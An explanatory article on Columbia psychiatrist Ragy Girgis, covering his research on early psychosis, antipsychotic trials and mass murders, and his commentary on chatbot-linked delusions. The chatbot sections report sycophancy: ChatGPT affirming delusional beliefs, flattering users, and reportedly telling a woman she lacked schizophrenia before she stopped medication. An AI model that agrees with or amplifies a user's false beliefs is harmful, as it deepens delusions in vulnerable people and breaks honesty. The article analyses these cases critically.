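# Ragy Girgis: psychosis researcher and commentator on AI chatbots

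## Who is Ragy Girgis?

Ragy Girgis is a professor of clinical psychiatry at Columbia University in New York and at the New York State Psychiatric Institute, a research hospital on the same campus. He studies the early stages of psychosis and directs the Center of Prevention and Evaluation (COPE), the institute's clinic for young adults at high risk of it. Outside psychiatry, he is best known from news stories about chatbots. Starting in June 2025, journalists asked him to explain why some people had become delusional during long conversations with programs such as ChatGPT. He later co-authored a study testing how ChatGPT answers psychotic messages. Columbia Magazine's *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist. Here's Why* (2026) calls him an "outspoken advocate for research on the issue."

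Psychosis is a state rather than a single disease. In *What is AI Psychosis?*, a National Academy of Medicine interview, Girgis defines it as having at least one of four kinds of symptom: delusions, hallucinations, disorganized speech or disorganized behavior. A delusion is a false, unusual belief held with complete conviction. Schizophrenia, the best-known psychotic disorder, usually lasts for life. Besides delusions and hallucinations, it can reduce motivation and weaken memory and attention. Girgis puts the risk of schizophrenia at about 1% in the general population and 9% for the child of an affected parent.

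Some people have odd and troubling ideas that they still partly doubt. Psychiatrists say these people are at clinical high risk for psychosis, or have prodromal psychosis. Only some of them develop a full psychotic disorder, and Girgis has spent much of his career trying to predict which ones.

A chatbot built on a large language model writes its replies by predicting which words are most likely to follow the conversation so far, based on patterns in a huge body of text.

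### Training and posts

Girgis graduated from the University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine in 2005 and did his residency, the hospital training of a new specialist, from 2005 to 2009. These dates come from Doximity, an online directory of US doctors, and may not be reliable. Doximity still lists him as an assistant professor and almost certainly gives the wrong place for his residency, the Cornell campus of NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital. Girgis says he trained at Columbia, and his official Columbia Psychiatry profile, *Ragy R Girgis, MD, MS*, also places his training there. The American College of Psychiatrists' *Former Laughlin Fellows* lists him under Columbia for 2009–2010 and a different fellow under Cornell.

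He then held a three-year research fellowship at Columbia and the institute, which ran to about 2012 if it began right after his residency. The New York State Psychiatric Institute's *InPsych Summer 2011* (2011) reports that he received a $60,000 grant for young investigators for a brain-imaging study of the antipsychotic risperidone. The institute also named him a Gray Matters Fellow for 2011–2012, for using the same imaging method in trials of new schizophrenia treatments.

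Girgis uses positron emission tomography, or PET. Researchers inject a weakly radioactive tracer that attaches to a chosen receptor in the brain, and the scanner shows where it collects. If a drug already occupies the receptor, less of the tracer attaches. Most antipsychotics work chiefly by blocking D2, a receptor for the signaling chemical dopamine, and Girgis wanted to know what they do at a closely related receptor, D3. He has studied this question for about fifteen years. He scanned patients on cariprazine and on brexpiprazole, two newer antipsychotics. OpenGrants, a database of public funding, lists an $843,322 award to him from the National Institute of Mental Health in fiscal year 2026 to study how the two drugs bind to D3 and whether that binding matters for symptoms and side effects. He won other grants to scan people who were not yet psychotic. The largest on record, listed in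 Columbia Psychiatry's *Recent Grants*, was $495,000 over three years from the Doris Duke Charitable Foundation.

After the fellowship he became an assistant professor. He was an associate professor by early 2020, according to the author's note to a book he published that February. He probably became a full professor around 2024, since an earlier version of Columbia Psychiatry's *Ragy R Girgis, MD, MS* already includes an honor from that year and lists him as a professor at the top but an associate professor further down. He was director of COPE by October 2022, according to a news release ScienceBlog carried that month. His other honors include a 2018 research award from the New York State branch of the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an organization for patients and families, and full membership of the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology in 2023.

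Columbia Magazine prints "'14PH" after his name, its shorthand for a 2014 graduate of Columbia's school of public health. He signs himself "MD, MS", so the degree was probably a Master of Science that he took early in his time on the faculty. The exact degree is a guess, because his Columbia profile lists only medical school, residency and fellowship under education.

### Two drug trials

Girgis also worked on treatments for people who already had schizophrenia. Psychiatrists turn to the antipsychotic clozapine when others have failed. Jeffrey Lieberman, later head of Columbia's psychiatry department, and Michael Phillips designed a trial in Beijing to test whether clozapine would help more as a patient's first drug. Between 1995 and 1998 they enrolled 160 people in a first episode of schizophrenia or a closely related disorder. They randomly assigned half to clozapine and half to chlorpromazine,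 an antipsychotic from the 1950s. The clozapine patients recovered faster and spent more of the first year in remission, but the chlorpromazine group had caught up by week 52.

Girgis was first author of the nine-year results, published in the British Journal of Psychiatry in 2011. The researchers were still following 124 of the 160 patients. From the second year to the ninth, the clozapine and chlorpromazine groups both spent 78% of the time in remission and 14% in relapse, although Girgis and his colleagues had expected clozapine's early advantage to lead to better long-term outcomes. Patients did stay on clozapine longer, for a median of 39 months against 23 for chlorpromazine, and fewer of those who started on clozapine developed tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that antipsychotics can cause.

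The double-blind phase lasted two years at most. Doctors then prescribed as they saw fit, and 30% of the chlorpromazine group took clozapine at some point. The results suggest that the choice of first drug doesn't change the course of the illness, but they don't compare nine years on one drug with nine years on the other. Novartis, which sold clozapine, paid for the study.

The other trial tested tocilizumab, an antibody that doctors prescribe for rheumatoid arthritis. It blocks the receptor for interleukin-6, a signaling protein of the immune system. Several lines of evidence connect schizophrenia with inflammation, and with interleukin-6 in particular. Girgis, Ciarleglio and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Clinical Trial of Tocilizumab*, gave 36 stable patients with lingering symptoms three monthly infusions of either tocilizumab or salt water. At week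 12 they found no effect on symptoms, thinking or daily functioning. A standard blood marker of inflammation did fall, so the drug was active in the body. Girgis and his colleagues suggest that it may not get into the brain. A trial of 36 people could also have missed a modest benefit.

The patients' level of inflammation at the start also did not predict who improved. British researchers later planned a trial only for people who show signs of inflammation and are within three years of their first diagnosis. The *Protocol for the Psychosis Immune Mechanism Stratified Medicine (PIMS) trial* sets out these criteria and specifies a single infusion of either tocilizumab or salt water.

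### The Columbia Mass Murder Database

The project that took Girgis furthest from the clinic began with the question of whether mass shooters are mentally ill, which comes up after almost every mass shooting in the United States. Published estimates of the share of mass shootings linked to mental illness ranged from 4.7% to 78%, depending on what the researchers counted as mental illness. Most of the studies also didn't compare the shooters with other killers.

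Girgis and Gary Brucato, a psychologist, led a team at COPE that tried to do better. *Psychotic symptoms in mass shootings v. mass murders not involving firearms* (Brucato, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2021) reports the first results, with Girgis as senior author. The team reviewed 14,785 murder cases from English-language lists, including academic collections, government data and popular websites such as Murderpedia. They kept killings between 1900 and 2019 in which three or more victims died in one event at one place. They excluded war, terrorism, gang violence, organized crime and killers who had moved from place to place.

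The lists contained little more than names. The team took nearly everything else from news reports published at the time of the crime and from police or court records, which were online for 11% of cases. They dropped 501 cases that had no such source in English. That left 1,315 mass murders, 855 committed with firearms and 460 by other means such as fire, explosives, stabbing or driving into a crowd.

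They found a history of psychotic symptoms in 8% of the mass shooters and 18% of the other mass murderers, or 11% overall. When they counted only symptoms active at the time of the killing, the figures were 5% and 15%. The gap remained when they required four victims instead of three, and it appeared both before and after 1970.

Eleven percent is far above the rate of psychosis in the general population, which Brucato and colleagues put at roughly 0.3 to 1%, so the data don't show that psychosis is irrelevant to mass murder. But even if psychosis had caused every mass murder by a person with a history of it, about nine in ten mass murders would have had other causes. The paper therefore concludes that policies aimed at serious mental illness may do little to prevent mass shootings, and that access to guns, drug and alcohol misuse, and criminal history deserve more attention.

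The difference between shooters and other killers may have more to do with access to guns than with psychosis. People with psychotic illness tend to have less money and fewer contacts, and US law can bar them from buying a firearm if a court has committed them to a hospital. Another finding fits less neatly with the headline. Among US mass shooters since 1970, 13% of those who used semi-automatic or automatic weapons had a history of psychotic symptoms, compared with 6% of those who used other guns.

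Diagnosis is the study's weak point. Nobody on the team examined these killers, and a 1910 newspaper story that doesn't mention hallucinations is poor evidence that there were none. Reporters may also favor cases with a psychiatric angle, which would push the figures up. Brucato and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that no better data exist. Columbia Psychiatry's announcement, *Researchers Issue First Report on Mass Shootings*, less carefully calls reported psychotic symptoms "serious mental illness," a broader term that many psychiatrists would also apply to severe depression.

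Girgis then led a study of 82 mass murders in schools and colleges. The main finding was that most of the killers had no severe psychiatric illness, according to Columbia Psychiatry's *New Findings from the Columbia Mass Murder Database*. All were male, and their average age was 28. In the October 2022 release, Girgis urged a focus on "the romanticization of guns and gun violence" rather than on predicting which individuals will kill, though a count of cases can't establish that this is the better approach.

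He had some public profile before the chatbot stories. Columbia interviewed him for its own news pages in *Is There a Link Between Mental Health and Mass Shootings?*, and Doximity lists press mentions of him from 2016, 2017 and 2023, all with headlines about schizophrenia research or treatment.

### Books and disclosed interests

Girgis has also written for readers outside psychiatry. Wipf and Stock, a religious publisher, released his 122-page book *On Satan, Demons, and Psychiatry* in February 2020. Writing as a psychiatrist and practicing Christian, he aims to correct misconceptions about serious mental illness among clergy and churchgoers. According to the bookseller Koorong's page, *On Satan, Demons, and Psychiatry* (2020), he argues that untreated mental illness could better explain some of the Bible's accounts of demonic possession. One of his examples is the possessed man whom Jesus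 heals by the Sea of Galilee. Girgis (2020), in *On Satan, Demons and Psychiatry*, works mainly from Luke's version and notes that Matthew describes two possessed men, while Luke and Mark describe one.

He and Brucato also wrote *Understanding and Caring for People with Schizophrenia*, a set of fifteen clinical cases. It challenges another misconception, which professionals share: that the symptoms of schizophrenia never respond to treatment and the mind inevitably decays.

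His financial interests lie mostly with the drug industry, as expected of someone who tests antipsychotics. In 2021 he disclosed research support from Otsuka, Allergan/Forest, BioAvantex and Genentech. Otsuka developed brexpiprazole, Forest held the US rights to cariprazine and Genentech sells tocilizumab, so three of the four had a stake in drugs he had studied.

In November 2025 he made a new disclosure in *The Rise of "AI Psychosis"*, an article on chatbots and delusions that he co-authored with Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. By then his research support came from Bristol Myers Squibb. He had consulted for Signant and Syneos Health, which provide clinical trial services, for the Journal of Clinical Psychiatry, and for Guidepoint and AlphaSights, which sell conversations with experts. He also received royalties from his two publishers. The disclosure describes all of this as unrelated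 to AI and lists no AI company, but it does not name the clients who paid Guidepoint and AlphaSights for his time.

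## What did he learn about early psychosis?

Girgis and his colleagues at COPE can pick out young people who are far more likely than their peers to become psychotic. In the group they followed most closely, 30% did so within two years. They still can't predict with much confidence which of them will, and no one has a proven way to prevent it.

### Rating a belief

COPE assesses and treats outpatients with attenuated psychotic symptoms, which fall short of full psychosis. Its staff use the Structured Interview for Psychosis-Risk Syndromes (SIPS), in which an interviewer asks about each kind of symptom and rates it from 0 to 6. *SIPS 5.6.1* (McGlashan, Walsh and Woods, 2017) lists unusual ideas, suspiciousness and grandiose ideas as separate items.

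In his National Academy of Medicine interview, Girgis describes a 1 or 2 on the scale as typical, a 3, 4 or 5 as attenuated, and a 6 as fully delusional. A belief's score depends mostly on conviction, or how sure the person is of it. Girgis describes conviction as ranging from 1 to 100% and counts only 100% as a delusion, because "even if they're 99%, there's an iota of doubt."

For example, a student might suspect that her neighbors are watching her. At 1 or 2, she sometimes wonders whether they can see into her room, and soon forgets about it. At 3, the idea keeps coming back and bothers her, though she thinks it's probably wrong. At 4, she thinks it's probably right and keeps the blinds shut. At 5, she is nearly certain and stays out late to avoid them, but when her brother points out that the neighbors have been on vacation all week, she admits she could be mistaken. At 6, she is certain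 they are watching, and when her brother tells her they are away, she decides they must have left a camera behind.

The percentages help explain the scale. Interviewers also consider how much a symptom disrupts the person's life, rather than simply converting a percentage into a rating.

A rating of 3 to 5 isn't enough by itself to put someone at clinical high risk. For the brain-imaging study described below, COPE also required that the symptom had occurred at least once a week for the past month, had begun or worsened by at least a point in the past year, and wasn't better explained by another disorder. A rating of 6 counts as conversion to full psychosis only if the symptom is present for at least an hour a day, four days a week, for a month, or if it leaves the person severely disorganized or dangerous.

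Girgis puts great weight on the last step, from 99% to 100% conviction. He says that psychosis is "not reversible" after that, meaning that the person will always be vulnerable to relapse, and he later explained the harm from chatbots in the same terms. Delusions can still fade with treatment, and he estimates that a third of patients do extremely well, almost all of them on medication for life. His claim that psychosis is irreversible is probably too strong as a general rule. The field's criteria for high risk include a category for people who have had only brief spells of fully psychotic symptoms, so complete conviction doesn't always lead to a lasting illness.

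### The 200 people at COPE

In 2017 Brucato, Girgis and their colleagues reported on 200 people at COPE who met the criteria for high risk. They interviewed each person at the start and then every three months for up to two years. Sixty people, or 30%, developed psychosis. The figure rose to about 38% when the researchers left out participants they had followed for less than two years.

Among the attenuated symptoms, unusual ideas and disorganized thinking best predicted conversion. Disorganized thinking shows up in interviews as speech that wanders or is hard to follow. The student's suspicion of her neighbors would have been a weaker sign. People with more negative symptoms, such as a loss of motivation or withdrawal from friends, were also more likely to convert. Other psychiatric diagnoses at the start didn't help predict conversion. A consortium of North American clinics had already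 found that unusual ideas and disorganized speech predicted psychosis, so the result is less likely to be due to chance at one clinic.

Many of the people who don't convert are still unwell. Some have anxiety or depression, and others go on having attenuated symptoms for years.

### Violent thoughts and violent acts

The team also studied violence in a cohort of 200, almost certainly the same people. The study appeared online in July 2017 and in print in 2018, with Brucato as first author and Girgis as senior author. The researchers used the SIPS interviews to identify who had thoughts of hurting others and who had acted violently, then classified the reports with a standard scheme from earlier research on violence and mental illness.

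At the start, 56 people (28%) reported violent thoughts and 12 (6%) had been violent in the previous six months. Eight people (4%) committed violence during the follow-up. Those who began with violent thoughts were 13.9 times as likely to commit violence as those without them, and 2.3 times as likely to develop psychosis. Those who had already been violent were 8.3 times as likely to commit violence as those who had not, and 2.4 times as likely to develop psychosis.

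These ratios are less useful for prediction than they sound. Only eight people became violent, so at least 48 of the 56 with violent thoughts did not, as far as the researchers knew. With so few cases, the 13.9 figure is also very imprecise. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Screening Those at Risk of Psychosis May Help Prevent Violence* (2017), staff also intervened with treatment and other measures for ten more participants whose thoughts had turned into plans. Some of them might otherwise have become violent, which would have changed the results in either direction.

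The more practical finding is that nobody disclosed violent thoughts when interviewers asked about them directly. People mentioned them instead when answering questions about psychotic thinking, such as whether they felt in control of their own minds. Brucato argues that people at this stage don't think to report the thoughts because they experience them as intrusions that aren't really theirs. Girgis compared the violent thoughts to suicidal thoughts in depression and hoped that less stigma would make patients more willing to talk.

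The people participants later attacked were never the ones they had thought about hurting at the start. The violence tended to happen close to the diagnosis of psychosis, on average within a week, though the timing varied a lot between people. Columbia University Irving Medical Center suggests that the attacks were impulsive and grew out of psychotic symptoms, which fits the data. The headline of its release also implies that screening may prevent violence, but the study didn't test that.

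In September 2017 Girgis began a federally funded project to follow up these results, which ran until May 2022 and received $592,441 in the 2020 fiscal year. *The Neurobiology of Violence in a Psychosis-Risk Cohort* starts from the point that violence is uncommon among people with psychosis, who are more often its victims. His team had already examined brain scans of 71 people from the first study and found a link between violent thoughts and the shape of the amygdala, a structure involved in fear and other emotions. The researchers now planned to scan participants at the start and again when they developed psychosis or reached two years in the study. They also planned to record psychopathic traits and criminal history, which they hadn't measured before and which could explain some of the violence.

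### Dopamine before psychosis

People with schizophrenia tend to release too much dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps control movement and motivation. Earlier studies had found that people at high risk of psychosis already make more dopamine there than others do. Girgis led a study, published in Molecular Psychiatry in 2021, that examined how much of this dopamine reaches the gaps between brain cells, where it acts.

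His team scanned 14 people at high risk and 14 healthy people of similar age. None of them took psychiatric medication or used drugs. The researchers used a PET tracer that attaches to D2 and especially D3 receptors, where it competes with dopamine. After a first scan, each participant swallowed 60 mg of methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin, and had a second scan. Methylphenidate stops cells from taking dopamine back in, so dopamine builds up between cells and pushes some of the tracer off the receptors. A larger percentage drop in tracer binding between scans therefore suggests that more dopamine was available.

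In the ventral striatum, the part most closely tied to reward, binding fell by 34% in the high-risk group and by 20% in the healthy group. The researchers found no difference between the groups in the other five regions they compared, or in any region before the drug.

The difference in the ventral striatum had a p-value of 0.023, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time if the groups were really the same. But the team looked at six regions, and if the regions were independent, at least one would show such a result by chance about 13% of the time. Across all regions together, the difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

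The excess dopamine was also in the ventral striatum, whereas most earlier work had found it in a neighboring area, the associative striatum. Girgis and his colleagues suggest that their participants were at an earlier stage, and that the excess might begin in the ventral striatum and spread as the illness develops. The idea is plausible, but one round of scans can't show a change over time, and the symptoms don't support it much either. High-risk participants with more dopamine in the ventral striatum had milder negative symptoms, and their attenuated delusions and hallucinations were no worse. The methylphenidate barely affected those symptoms.

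Only two of the 14 developed schizophrenia, one after three months and the other after 21, so the study couldn't show whether extra dopamine predicts conversion. MedPath's *A Multimodal Imaging Study of Dopamine in Early Psychosis* describes Columbia's plan for a much larger study, which would recruit 115 people at high risk, give them a similar methylphenidate test with a different tracer, and follow them for two years. If a fifth of them convert, there will be about 23 cases.

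### Does early treatment help?

Girgis says his whole career is based on intervening before delusions become fixed. He, Jeffrey Lieberman and the neurologist Scott Small made the case at length in *Early Detection and Preventive Intervention in Schizophrenia* (2019). The paper begins with people who are already psychotic, for whom the evidence is better.

People in developed countries have psychotic symptoms for an average of about a year before they get treatment. Those who wait longer tend to do worse. People in a first episode respond better to antipsychotics than long-term patients do, and brain scans show gray matter shrinking over the course of the illness. The three authors think this evidence suggests that psychosis itself damages the brain and that prompt treatment could limit the damage. Alternatively, some illnesses may both come on slowly and be harder to treat. People with such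 an illness would get help later and do worse even if the delay did no harm.

One way to test the two explanations is to shorten the delay and see whether patients do better. Researchers in Norway and Denmark ran a public information campaign and an early detection service in two of four health districts, then followed 281 patients. Patients in the districts with the campaign had gone untreated for 5 weeks, compared with 16 weeks in the other two. Two years later they had fewer negative, cognitive and depressive symptoms, although both groups had received the same treatment. This is good evidence that earlier treatment helps, but the study was observational, and the campaign may also have brought in people who would have done better anyway.

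A US trial tested better rather than faster care in 404 patients with a first episode of psychosis. The program combined carefully managed medication, therapy, family education, and help with work or school. Compared with usual care, it improved quality of life and overall symptoms by about 0.3 standard deviations, a modest gain. It had no effect on delusions and hallucinations specifically, on hospital stays, or on applications for disability benefits.

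Treating people before they become psychotic is harder to justify, chiefly because most of them never will. More than 70% of the people who met high-risk criteria in the early studies did not develop a psychotic disorder in the next two to five years, according to Lieberman, Small and Girgis. Later studies found even lower rates of psychosis. Gonzalo Salazar de Pablo and colleagues combined the available studies in JAMA Psychiatry in 2021 and estimated the risk at 15% after one year, 19% after two and 25% after three. A Neurotorium teaching slide, *Transition risk for individuals at clinical high-risk for psychosis* (2026), still cites their analysis. COPE's 30% within two years is well above their 19%, perhaps because a specialist clinic attracts people who are already getting worse.

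At the average rate, a doctor who gave 100 high-risk people a preventive drug for two years would treat 81 who wouldn't have converted in that time. This matters most for antipsychotics, which can have serious side effects. In a trial of olanzapine with 60 people, fewer of those on the drug converted, but the difference could have been due to chance, and side effects led participants to drop out. The low accuracy of the criteria also kept the high-risk state from becoming an official diagnosis in 2013. The American Psychiatric Association put it in an appendix of its diagnostic manual, among conditions that need more research.

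Safer treatments would make the false alarms easier to accept, but promising early results have not held up. In a trial of 81 people, those who took omega-3 fatty acids, found in fish oil, were less likely to develop psychosis than those who took a placebo. A later trial of 304 people found no difference. Cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people question troubling thoughts, has had mixed results.

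In the most recent overall analysis, *Preventing psychosis in people at clinical high risk* (2025), Minichino, Davies and colleagues combined randomized trials published up to November 2023 and found no treatment with a strong, lasting effect on any outcome they examined. For cognitive behavioral therapy, nine trials gave an odds ratio of 0.64 for conversion to psychosis within a year. This means that the odds of converting (the probability of converting divided by the probability of not converting) were 0.64 times those in the comparison group. If 15 of every 100 people would otherwise convert, that ratio would bring the number down to about 10. This would be a worthwhile reduction, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 1.06, so the trials are also compatible with no benefit.

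Lieberman, Small and Girgis acknowledged in 2019 that no treatment had been shown to prevent conversion, yet they called prevention "no longer a fantasy but a realistic goal." Trials since then give little reason to share their optimism about current treatments. A stronger argument for clinics like COPE than prevention is that treatment can ease attenuated symptoms and regular interviews give staff a chance to notice a first episode soon after it starts.

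## How did he come to speak about chatbots, and what does he say?

When journalists asked Girgis about chatbots, he answered with ideas he already used at COPE. His main claim is that a chatbot that agrees with a vulnerable person's unusual belief can make them more certain of it, sometimes to the point of delusion.

### From Futurism to Columbia Magazine

His earliest known comments on chatbots appeared in June 2025 in *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions*, an article on the technology news site Futurism. Families had told the site's reporters about relatives who became obsessed with ChatGPT and believed, for example, that they had to save the planet from climate disaster. Girgis read some of the chatbot's replies and criticized them, saying, "You do not feed into their ideas. That is wrong." He also said a chatbot can act like peer pressure and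 "fan the flames" in someone who is already vulnerable.

TIME quoted him on August 5. On November 21 he and Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia colleague, discussed five reported cases in *AI Psychosis* (2025), an episode of the Psychiatry & Psychotherapy Podcast, and they co-wrote the accompanying article. He commented in the Guardian in March 2026, appeared on a technology podcast in April and spoke to Columbia Magazine in July. His longest account is the National Academy of Medicine interview. It probably dates from around the end of 2025, since he says journalists had begun contacting him six or seven months earlier.

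He explains there that many of the experts who comment on AI psychosis come from his own field, because they study conviction and attenuated symptoms. As a result, readers have mostly heard from specialists in people at high risk of psychosis. An expert on bipolar disorder might have said more about mania and lost sleep, which appear in several of the published cases.

### How agreement raises conviction

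Girgis argues that chatbots can strengthen unusual ideas that people still partly doubt. He thinks most people have ideas like this. If someone mentions one to a chatbot and it agrees, the person becomes surer. The reply reads as if a human wrote it, so the person takes it more seriously than an article making the same point. Girgis gives examples of conviction rising from 1 to 2%, from 20 to 30% or, at worst, from 99 to 100%. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from measurements of chatbot users.

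Chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Jutla and colleagues give two reasons for it. A user's false claims become part of the conversation that the chatbot uses to produce its next reply. Developers also train chatbots on human feedback, which tends to reward agreeable answers. As a result, a chatbot may add details to a user's belief and make a better case for it than the user did. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering.

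One case in their article shows how this could work. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history, came to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. He kept asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and the chatbot assured him more than fifty times that it was. He presumably still had doubts if he kept asking, so the case fits Girgis's account well. But the details come from news reports, which can't show how sure Brooks was at each stage.

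Girgis sees this as a stronger form of an old problem. Before chatbots, patients at his clinic often told staff that articles, videos and online "rabbit holes" had reinforced their unusual ideas. Social media made such material easier to find by selecting posts to match a user's interests. A chatbot goes further because it answers immediately and responds to what the user has just written. He bases this comparison on clinical experience rather than a study.

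He applies the same reasoning to suicide. A chatbot that affirms a person's hopelessness may strengthen it, just as it may strengthen an unusual belief. He doesn't count these cases as psychosis, but he often discusses the two together.

### Who is at risk?

Girgis says the average person generally doesn't need to worry that a chatbot will cause delusions. He is concerned about people who have a psychotic disorder, already half believe something unusual, or have certain personality traits. In the TIME article *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis* (Hart, 2025), he describes people who are socially awkward, struggle to regulate their emotions, and have an overactive fantasy life. Elsewhere he lists unstable moods, difficulty tolerating anxiety, an unclear sense of identity, and poor reality testing, which means trouble telling one's own thoughts from reality.

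The list seems to be based on psychodynamic theory and ideas about what makes people receptive to fringe beliefs, not on studies of chatbot users. Many people have one or more of these traits and never become psychotic, so the list would be a poor way to identify who is at risk.

A separate risk is that a chatbot will persuade people who already have schizophrenia to stop taking their medication. One woman told Futurism that her sister had managed schizophrenia with medication for years, then stopped taking it after ChatGPT told her she didn't have the illness. *ChatGPT Is Telling People With Psychiatric Problems to Go Off Their Meds*, a second Futurism story that week, by Al-Sibai, quotes Girgis calling this risk the "greatest danger" he can imagine the technology posing to someone with a mental illness.

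He later told ReachMD, a medical broadcaster, that this is probably the most common type of AI psychosis, though he gave no figures. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a related case of a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice.

### What does he want people to do?

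He advises users not to rely on chatbots for therapy or emotional support. He tells families to look out for someone who spends many hours with a chatbot, becomes more absorbed in fringe ideas, withdraws from friends, does worse at work or school, or stops taking medication.

Girgis says clinicians should treat heavy chatbot use like any other harmful habit. They should win the patient's trust, explain what may be happening and help the patient cut down. The article he wrote with Jutla also suggests asking patients how often they use chatbots and what for. He told the National Academy of Medicine that cutting down "should be adequate," and that other treatment depends on the person. That may be true for someone who still has doubts, but a person with full psychosis usually needs more.

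He wants companies to remind users often that they aren't talking to a human, and to work with psychiatrists to detect unhealthy use. He calls himself a proponent of AI and sees a role for it in predicting the course of an illness and monitoring patients' response to treatment.

He also wants chatbots to stop conversations about delusions and direct the user to help. In his example, the chatbot says that it can't really confirm what the user is describing, suggests seeking help and lists numbers to call. In Columbia Magazine, Jutla proposes a gentle pause in which the chatbot also explains that it is not a person or a therapist.

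Hamilton Morrin, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London who led a review of AI-related delusions in Lancet Psychiatry, warns that people with delusions may withdraw if someone challenges them directly. Girgis's suggested wording avoids part of this problem because it doesn't tell users they are wrong. Ending the conversation could still feel like a rejection, though. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, told TIME that giving up a chatbot can hurt like a breakup. A chatbot could instead acknowledge that a user is frightened without agreeing that the neighbors are spying on her, and then suggest someone to call. It would take a trial to find out whether this works better than simply ending the conversation.

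### How common is it?

Nobody has a reliable count of AI psychosis cases. Girgis, relying on news stories and lawsuits, told the National Academy of Medicine that reported cases were in the double digits, although hundreds of millions of people used AI. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expected a wave of patients after reading such stories, but he says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that it never came.

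Hospital records provide better evidence. Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. They found 38 with signs of harm from chatbot use, most often delusions, suicidal thinking or self-harm.

A larger American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), followed in October 2026. The researchers searched for AI-related words in the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee since December 2022. They kept only patients with a psychotic disorder and read the notes to judge how each had used AI. They concluded that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total. Clinicians recorded 24 of these cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released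 GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy.

Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of psychotic patients who had used AI without apparent harm and 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

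This supports Girgis's focus on the early stages of illness. It doesn't show how likely first-episode patients are to have the problem, because the paper doesn't report how many the hospital treated. The result fits less well with his view that established patients who stop their medication are the most common type. Only 11 of the 28 were past their first episode, and the paper doesn't report whether any of them had stopped medication.

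The 0.013% figure is probably too low even for this hospital, because the researchers could find a case only if a clinician had written down the chatbot use. It is also a poor guide to the rate in the general public. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people, but many of them might have been ill anyway.

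### Can a chatbot create a delusion?

Girgis says that chatbots reinforce unusual ideas but don't create them. By his definition, however, a belief held with 60% conviction is not yet a delusion, so a chatbot that raised the conviction to 100% would have helped to create one. He seems to mean that the user supplies the original idea, and that a chatbot can't make someone psychotic without an existing vulnerability. In their article, he and Jutla are a little more cautious about where the idea comes from, and allow that a chatbot might help introduce a new delusion.

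The best-documented challenge comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic or manic. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking ChatGPT whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it couldn't replace him or download his consciousness. But it also said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and as she grew more convinced, it told her she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could communicate with him.

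The case fits Girgis's account better than the woman's history first suggests. She brought up the idea herself, and she had depression, anxiety and a longstanding tendency toward magical thinking. She was also taking methylphenidate, the dopamine-raising stimulant from Girgis's brain-imaging study. Pierre and colleagues think other apparently healthy people in the news may also have had undetected risk factors. Still, after reading the woman's chat logs, they concluded that the chatbot had helped her delusions form.

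A Danish case is harder to explain in this way. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Klaus Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use. Over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he became manic and believed he had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from US tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs.

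Even this doesn't rule out a hidden vulnerability. Girgis points out that some genetic risk comes from new mutations, which a family history wouldn't reveal. The illness may also have begun before the heavy chatbot use. Karthik Sarma, a co-author of the UCSF report, compares such use in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* to the many showers that one of his patients takes when manic. He says the showers are an early sign of the episode and don't cause it.

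The Vanderbilt researchers classified 18 of their 28 cases as worsening of existing symptoms and only three as new symptoms in previously healthy people. This gives Girgis some support, although the researchers worked from clinicians' notes and used unvalidated categories.

His position is also difficult to disprove. If almost everyone has unusual ideas and vulnerability can be invisible, he can explain any new case by saying the person was already at risk. A fairer test would assess people before they start using chatbots heavily and then see who becomes delusional. Until then, the evidence supports the narrower claim that most known cases involve people with other risk factors.

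### Is complete conviction irreversible?

The UCSF case also bears on Girgis's claim that complete conviction is irreversible. The patient's delusions resolved completely, and she left the hospital after seven days. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. The delusions returned three months later, after more lost sleep and chatbot use. This time ChatGPT had done little to encourage them, and she found the newer model "much harder to manipulate." She recovered again after three days in the hospital and another course of the antipsychotic.

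Her relapse fits his view that people remain vulnerable after a psychotic episode, but she recovered twice, which shows that complete conviction can be reversed. Girgis himself estimates that about 10% of patients with psychosis reach almost complete remission.

Seven months after leaving the hospital, the Danish student had no psychiatric symptoms and was working full time. That is too short a period to rule out a relapse, but his delusions are hard to call irreversible. Jutla and colleagues make a more careful claim in the article Girgis co-wrote, that a belief held with complete conviction may be impossible to challenge. That would still be a good reason to intervene early.

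### What should people call it?

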